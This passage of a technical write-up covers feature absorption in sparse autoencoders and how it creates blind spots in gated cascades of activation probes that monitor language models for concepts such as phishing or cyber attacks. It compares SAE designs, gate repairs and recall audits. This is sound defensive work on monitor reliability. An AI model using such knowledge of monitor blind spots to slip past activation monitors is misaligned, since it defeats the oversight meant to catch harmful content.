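On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than traditional SAEs. It explained slightly less variance than batch TopK SAEs and about 2% more than Matryoshka SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a way to avoid both hedging and the longer training time of Matryoshka SAEs.

The penalty probably works less well on absorption like that of "short", whose latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If its similarity to the general latent is about the same, the squared penalty is 0.014, compared with 0.5 in the toy case. Another neighbour may well be more similar to it than the general latent is.

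*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the latents' activity as well as their decoder directions. For each latent and its nearest neighbour, it computes the L2 norm of each one's activations across a batch, adds the two norms, and multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of their decoder directions.

The toy model's frequencies show how this differs from L1. In 100 inputs, the parent is alone on 20 and accompanied by the child on 5:

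| | Total L1 | Sum of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 30.0 | 7.24 |
| One-third absorption | 28.6 | 7.07 |
| Full absorption | 27.1 | 7.63 |

L1 falls steadily as absorption grows, whereas the sum of lengths falls at first and then rises, ending higher at full absorption than at none. On its own, the sum would therefore favour partial absorption here. The similarity factor corrects this, because it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular and grows with absorption. Jin and colleagues derive a condition under which the sum rises with absorption. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked in trained SAEs.

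*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design in which a latent fires only if two preliminary units are both active. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 between 8 and 64, its absorption scores tended to be lower than those of TopK SAEs, while splitting was about the same. The paper suggests that the double requirement keeps a specific latent from firing when a more general unit is off, but does not test this explanation separately.

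### How much absorption remains

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because L0, training data and scoring vary. Jin and colleagues trained four of the designs under the same conditions, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five random seeds each:

| Design | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Preservation of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
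| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |

The last column compares the language model's predictions with and without the SAE's reconstruction, and 1 would mean no change. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because it reduces absorption without harming reconstruction. For a gate, the Matryoshka SAE is the better choice on these figures, since it has about half the absorption and its score in the last column is barely lower. The gap between C²R and OrtSAE is within the variation between seeds.

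They also tested C²R at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, and report that it had the lowest absorption on both. Absorption therefore also occurs in Qwen3-8B, which is newer than the models in the earlier absorption studies, and at least one partial remedy helps there too.

The best of these designs still leaves some absorption, with scores of 0.036 at an L0 of 100, and 0.05 at an L0 of 40 in Bussmann and colleagues' test. If a score of 0.036 came entirely from parent latents failing to fire, about 36 of every 1,000 words would not open their letter's gate, and the same words would fail every time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes that Matryoshka training does not fully fix the faults of SAEs. The absorption scores exclude misses with other causes and the false alarms that hedging adds.

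Operators can benefit from this work without training their own dictionary. According to Bolik and colleagues, the open Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, are JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss. That loss should make Google's recommended low L0 much safer for gates, but nobody seems to have published first-letter scores for these SAEs.

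## Repairing and testing a gate on an existing dictionary

An operator who can't retrain a dictionary can still change which latents open the gate and how the gate reads them. Researchers have tested some of these repairs in other kinds of cascade, and others follow only from the theory of absorption. None of them removes the need to test the gate on each child concept.

### Combining split latents

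If several latents split the parent concept, the gate can open when any of them fires. In the Gemma Scope dictionary that split "L", a gate that opens when either latent 7112 or 7657 fires would cover both lowercase and capital tokens. The second latent adds one dot product per token and its own false alarms.

Combining split latents repairs splitting but can leave a lot of absorption. Studies of absorption have tested this repair indirectly, because Chanin and colleagues count a token as absorbed only if all the split latents are inactive. In their geometric study, Zhang and colleagues started with the latent that best matched a letter's probe and added up to ten others, each only if it raised the group's F1 by more than 0.03. Even with these groups, the absorption rate was 22% to 32% in the sparsest TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents.

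The 0.03 rule also suits a classifier better than a gate, because a latent that detects one rare child concept hardly changes F1 but may be the only one that opens the gate for that concept. An operator should judge each extra latent by how much recall it adds for individual child concepts and how often it fires on other text.

Requiring several latents to fire at once would reduce false alarms, but it is a bad idea for a gate because the gate would miss too many of the concept's tokens. Zhang and colleagues took all the latents that each fired on at least 70% of a letter's tokens. For 99% of letters in ReLU SAEs and 84% in TopK SAEs, these latents all fired together on less than 70% of the letter's tokens.

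### Adding the absorbing latents

The gate can be repaired by letting absorbing latents open it too. On "short", latent 1085 fires strongly while the "starts with S" latent is silent, so a gate that opened on either latent would let the detector run on that word. It is harder to find all the other latents that absorb the feature.

One way to find absorbing latents is to look for those whose decoder direction resembles a probe for the parent concept. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe. If the 16,000 latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary had random directions, roughly 1,800 would exceed a cut-off of 0.025. Almost none would exceed 0.1, but that cut-off would miss absorbing latents that contain only a little of the parent's direction and make up for it by firing strongly.

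Another way to detect absorption is to look for a mismatch between a latent's encoder and its decoder. In the δ example, the child's latent reads only the child's direction but also writes part of the parent's. Chanin and colleagues suggested this method but did not test it, and they warned that such mismatches can have other causes. One likely cause is overlap between unrelated features.

The mismatch can also be too small to notice. At full absorption in the δ example, the child latent's encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the decoder direction of latent 1085 differed from its encoder direction only by an S component of 0.12, their similarity would be about 0.99.

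With labelled examples, the operator can search more directly by collecting the parent's cases that the gate missed and counting which latents fired on them. Zhang and colleagues found that a latent's precision for the letter was already a good guide to whether it was an absorbing latent.

How much recall this recovers depends on how many latents share the absorption. The S latent in the 4,000-latent TopK SAE is a favourable case because latent 2108 alone absorbs nearly half of the tokens the S latent misses. Adding latent 2108 to the gate would raise recall from 0.77 to about 0.87.

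The list is usually much longer. In the 65,000-latent TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents. In TopK SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of at most 80, a letter's absorbing latents together accounted for 50% to 71% of the parent's misses. Adding them all to a gate with a recall of 0.60 would raise its recall to between 0.80 and 0.88. The gain could be smaller, because Zhang and colleagues identified the latents from the same tokens they used to calculate these shares.

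Absorbing latents also fire on many words that start with other letters, so the gate would open much more often when it shouldn't. And reading 79 more latents takes almost as many dot products as running 100 child probes without a gate. Nobody seems to have tested a gate built this way.

### Adding up the parent's direction

Instead of listing absorbing latents, an operator can measure how much of the parent's direction all the active latents write together. Let $z_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and $u$ the parent's direction, with length 1. The score is

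$$s(x) = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot u)$$

In the δ example, the parent's latent writes exactly $u$, and the child's latent writes δ times $u$ plus the child's own direction. When only the parent is present, the score is 1. When the child is present too, the parent's latent contributes 1 − δ and the child's contributes δ, so the score is

$$(1-\delta) + \delta = 1$$

for every degree of absorption. A gate that opened at a score of 0.5 would miss neither case.

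Evidence from real dictionaries offers some support for this. The SAEBench absorption score sums the same kind of contributions from the main latents and the others. Zhang and colleagues report that on "stasis", where the S latent does not fire, latent 2108 alone contributes about 1.15 times as much of the S direction as the activation contains. On "stal" it contributes about twice as much, so the score can also be too high. These are strong examples of absorption, and nobody appears to have measured how often the score gives false alarms when used as a gate.

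Those could be a problem, because every active latent adds something to the score. In the layer 3 dictionary with the "short" latent, about 59 latents are active on an average token. If the S latent normally fires at 1, it contributes about 0.6. If the other 58 also fire at 1 and point in random directions, their combined contribution varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.16. But if they fire at 5, as latent 1085 does on "short", the standard deviation is about 0.8, which could easily hide the S latent's contribution.

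There is a more basic objection. The sum is equal to

$$s(x) = u \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{dec})$$

so it is just a linear readout of the SAE's reconstruction. An operator who knows $u$ could apply it to the activation itself, which takes one dot product and avoids the reconstruction error. That is a linear probe, and Smith and colleagues' probes for harmful intent also did better on the activation than on the reconstruction.

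The sum is still useful for diagnosis because it shows which latents supplied the parent's direction on a missed input. It can also help if a system has stored its active latents but not the much larger activations.

The same reasoning suggests that the decoder direction of the parent's latent could serve as a probe, which would take no labels to obtain. In the δ example, this direction is exactly the parent's direction, even at full absorption. Applying it to the activation, in place of the encoder row, gives a score of 1 whether or not the child is present. On a real model, overlapping features would add errors, and the operator would still need labelled examples to set a threshold and check recall. The method is derived from the toy model and has not been tested as a gate.

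### Lower thresholds and targets for each stage

The face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) is a good model for setting thresholds. Viola and Jones trained each stage with AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers and by default aims for a low error rate. They then lowered the threshold so that the stage would miss as few faces as possible. The first stage compares the brightness of just a few areas in an image patch. At the lower threshold, it kept every face in a validation set and let through 40% of the patches without faces.

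This is an unusual aim. Viola and Jones point out in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that machine learning algorithms typically try to achieve low error rather than extremely high detection rates.

For each stage, they set a limit on how many faces it could lose and a minimum reduction in false alarms. They kept adding brightness comparisons to the stage until it met both targets on the validation set. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces reaching them keep

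$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

of the faces overall. If each stage also lets through 40% of the other patches, only about one in 10,000 of those survives all ten. The finished detector had 38 stages. At 99% per stage it would have kept only 68% of the faces, so a longer cascade needs stricter targets.

A concept cascade usually has fewer levels than the face detector, but it needs a separate detection target for each child. All the face detector's stages look for faces, so one detection rate describes each stage fairly well. A gate for cyber attacks could keep 99% of attacks overall and still discard all the phishing attacks. To prevent this, the operator can find the highest gate threshold for each child that keeps 95% of that child's labelled examples, then set the gate to the lowest of these thresholds.

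A low threshold reduces the savings. If every gate in the example with 5,000 children opened on 40% of tokens, the cascade would take 2,050 dot products per token instead of 250, still well below the 5,050 needed to run everything. If each child detector fired wrongly once in a thousand tokens, the average number of false alarms would rise from 0.2 to 2 per token.

Choosing all of a cascade's thresholds together is a hard search problem, so Viola and Jones used targets for each stage, and Armano likewise recommends accepting a suboptimal solution. In a cascade with only two levels, the operator can set each gate separately.

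When an SAE has set the latent's output to zero, the operator can sometimes still read the score from before that step. A gate could compute this score from the parent's encoder row alone and open whenever it is positive. In TopK SAEs with an L0 of 20, such a gate would have opened on 85% to 96% of the tokens where a child's latent fired and the parent's did not. It would also open on other tokens where competition between latents had set the parent's output to zero, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of those would be false alarms.

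In ReLU SAEs, the silent parent's score was zero or negative but still in the top 0.3% to 3% of all latents' scores on the token. This suggests that a threshold below zero might recover some cases. The ranking isn't strong evidence, though, because it compares different latents on one token, whereas a threshold has to separate one latent's scores on different tokens. At full absorption in the δ example, the parent's encoder score is zero both when the child is present and when the input is empty, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

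### A second look at uncertain cases

An operator can also keep a stricter threshold and pass uncertain inputs to a better detector of the same parent concept, as in the Gemini probe cascade. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can do this without calling another language model. The detector, a truncated polynomial classifier, starts with an ordinary linear probe and can add terms for interactions between pairs of activation entries, then groups of three, and so on.

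They trained the terms one at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the classifier works at whatever point it stops. After each term, the classifier converts its total score into a probability of harm. It stops and answers if that probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, and otherwise adds the next term.

Oldfield and colleagues tested polynomials with up to five terms on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, using activations from four models with up to 30 billion parameters. The cascade performed about as well as running every term, but used only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe. For some models and kinds of harmful prompt, the polynomial's accuracy was up to 10% higher than the linear probe's.

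If the first term gives an attack a confident negative score, the attack is not checked again, as in the Gemini cascade. A gate therefore needs a much lower τ for stopping with a negative answer. A high score can open the gate without further terms.

The extra terms also need more computation than a linear child probe. In the tested version, each of the four higher terms uses 64 dot products, for a total of 256, while running 100 child probes takes only 100 dot products. The polynomial is therefore worthwhile mainly when the detectors behind the gate need a lot of computation.

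Uncertain inputs can also go to a person. *A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization* proposes sending doubtful documents to another classifier or to manual labelling. Its reliability score compares each chosen category with its siblings and gives less weight to levels of the tree with more errors. On three sets of categories for Reuters news, 75% to 96% of the documents that the method set aside had wrong labels. But the classifier in that test always chose a branch, so the result doesn't show how well the method would recover inputs that a gate wrongly blocked.

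### Letting a child open the gate

Phishing is a kind of cyber attack, so if a phishing detector fires, a cyber attack is present too. Armano states this as a consistency rule for sorting documents, where a document given a label must also be given all of that label's ancestors. A monitor could follow the rule by marking the parent concept as present whenever a detector for one of its children fires, and then running the other detectors behind that gate.

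However, the child detector has to run first, which the gate was supposed to avoid. This adds little computation if the child detectors are latents in an ordinary SAE, because the encoder has already computed them. Those latents could open the gate for a set of child probes or for detectors that need more computation. If the only child detectors are probes, running all of them to decide whether to run them would save no computation, but the operator could keep a few important ones running all the time.

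False alarms limit how many children should be able to open a gate. If 100 children each fire wrongly on one token in a thousand, independently, they wrongly open the gate on about 10% of tokens. Requiring a higher score to open the gate than to report the child would reduce these errors but also recover fewer of the parent's misses.

Lim and colleagues tested three related methods for sorting documents through a tree. The first lowers the thresholds. The second, restricted voting, changes the routes through the tree so that rejected documents can be considered again. The third, the extended multiplicative method, combines scores from different levels. All three reduced blocking and improved accuracy with support vector machines on Reuters articles, and restricted voting worked best.

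Suppose a multiplicative rule labels a message as phishing when the product of the parent's and child's probabilities is at least 0.25. A parent probability of 0.30 and a child probability of 0.95 give 0.285, so the rule applies the label, while a gate requiring a parent probability of at least 0.5 would have rejected it. The rule requires running the child, and it can't repair full absorption if the parent's latent supplies the first factor, because that factor, and therefore the product, would be zero.

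### Testing recall for every child

The same test applies to every repair. On a random sample of inputs, the monitor runs every child detector regardless of the gate and records whether the gate would have opened. The operator then calculates, for each child, the share of confirmed occurrences on which the gate would have opened. This audit gives a separate figure for each child, unlike the blocking factor introduced by Lim and colleagues, which gives one per gate.

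Zhang and colleagues did something similar with two-letter prefixes. They counted a prefix as covered if its letter's main latent fired on at least half of the prefix's tokens. In the 65,000-latent TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, only 62% of prefixes were covered. Coverage was 100% at an L0 of 160, and 99% in the 4,000-latent TopK SAE with an L0 of 40. Half is a very low standard for a gate, so even the dictionaries with high coverage could have had prefixes with poor recall.

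A stricter recall standard requires more test examples. If a gate's true recall for a child concept is 95%, the chance that it opens on all of $n$ independent examples is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. An operator who tests 59 examples without a miss can therefore state with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. Showing 99% recall with the same confidence takes 299 examples without a miss.

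A good gate can fail this test by bad luck. With a true recall of 0.99, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 examples without a miss. Allowing a few misses requires more examples but makes the test fairer:

| Misses allowed | Examples needed to show 95% recall | Examples needed to show 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

With 153 examples and up to three misses allowed, a gate with a recall of 0.99 passes about 93% of the time. The operator should fix both numbers before testing, because continuing to collect examples until the gate passes would make the stated confidence too high.

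The examples also have to differ in wording, language and kind of text. Fifty-nine uses of the word "phishing" in one document are not 59 independent tests, since the same latent will probably absorb the parent each time. An operator who adds latents or changes the threshold after looking at the misses has to test the repaired gate on a new set of examples.

Running the audit takes little computation. In the cascade with 5,000 children, ignoring the gates on 1% of tokens raises the average from 250 dot products per token to about 298. Checking the results takes more effort because some of a child detector's firings are false. If phishing appears on one token in a million and the phishing detector fires wrongly on one in a thousand, there are about 1,000 false firings for every real occurrence. The gate should be shut on most of these, so counting them as misses would greatly overstate its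 miss rate. A person or a more accurate classifier has to confirm which firings are real before misses are counted.

Phishing messages that the phishing detector also misses won't show up in such a sample. To include them, the operator needs labelled messages from another source.

A quicker check for absorption needs labels but no probe. Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens starting with a given letter on which a child's latent fired and no main latent did. Across TopK SAEs, the share of such tokens correlated at 0.975 with their probe-based absorption rate. The check would help an operator choose between dictionaries, but it can't replace measuring recall because it leaves out misses where no child's latent fires.

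### What to do about rare children

Testing all 5,000 children at the 95% standard takes at least 295,000 confirmed examples, and the 99% standard takes about 1.5 million. Random sampling won't supply enough examples of rare concepts. For a child that occurs once in a million tokens, finding 59 examples requires sampling about 59 million tokens. If the audit covers 1% of traffic, the monitor has to process 5.9 billion tokens.

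Complete absorption is much easier to find. If a gate's recall for a child is 0.5 or more, it has at most about a 3% chance of staying shut on all five of five independent examples. Five examples per child, or 25,000 in total, are therefore enough to identify most children for which the gate never opens. The operator can then save the larger tests for children that look doubtful or would be especially harmful to miss.

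For children with too few real examples, people or language models can write some. Fifty-nine varied phishing messages are easy to produce, but testing on them shows only whether the gate opens on messages like those. The operator should report recall on them separately from recall on real examples, and replace them as real ones turn up.

The encoder may help decide which children to test first. In the δ example, the parent's encoder row contains −δ times the child's direction, so a strongly negative dot product between the two is a warning sign. Checking every parent against its 100 children takes 5,000 dot products in total and only has to be done once. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way to find blind spots, and children without a negative dot product would still need testing.

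Finally, an operator can leave a child probe outside the cascade. If 500 of the 5,000 child probes had too few examples to test, the monitor could run those 500 on every token and gate the rest. That would take about 730 dot products per token instead of 250, still only 14% of the number needed to run every probe.
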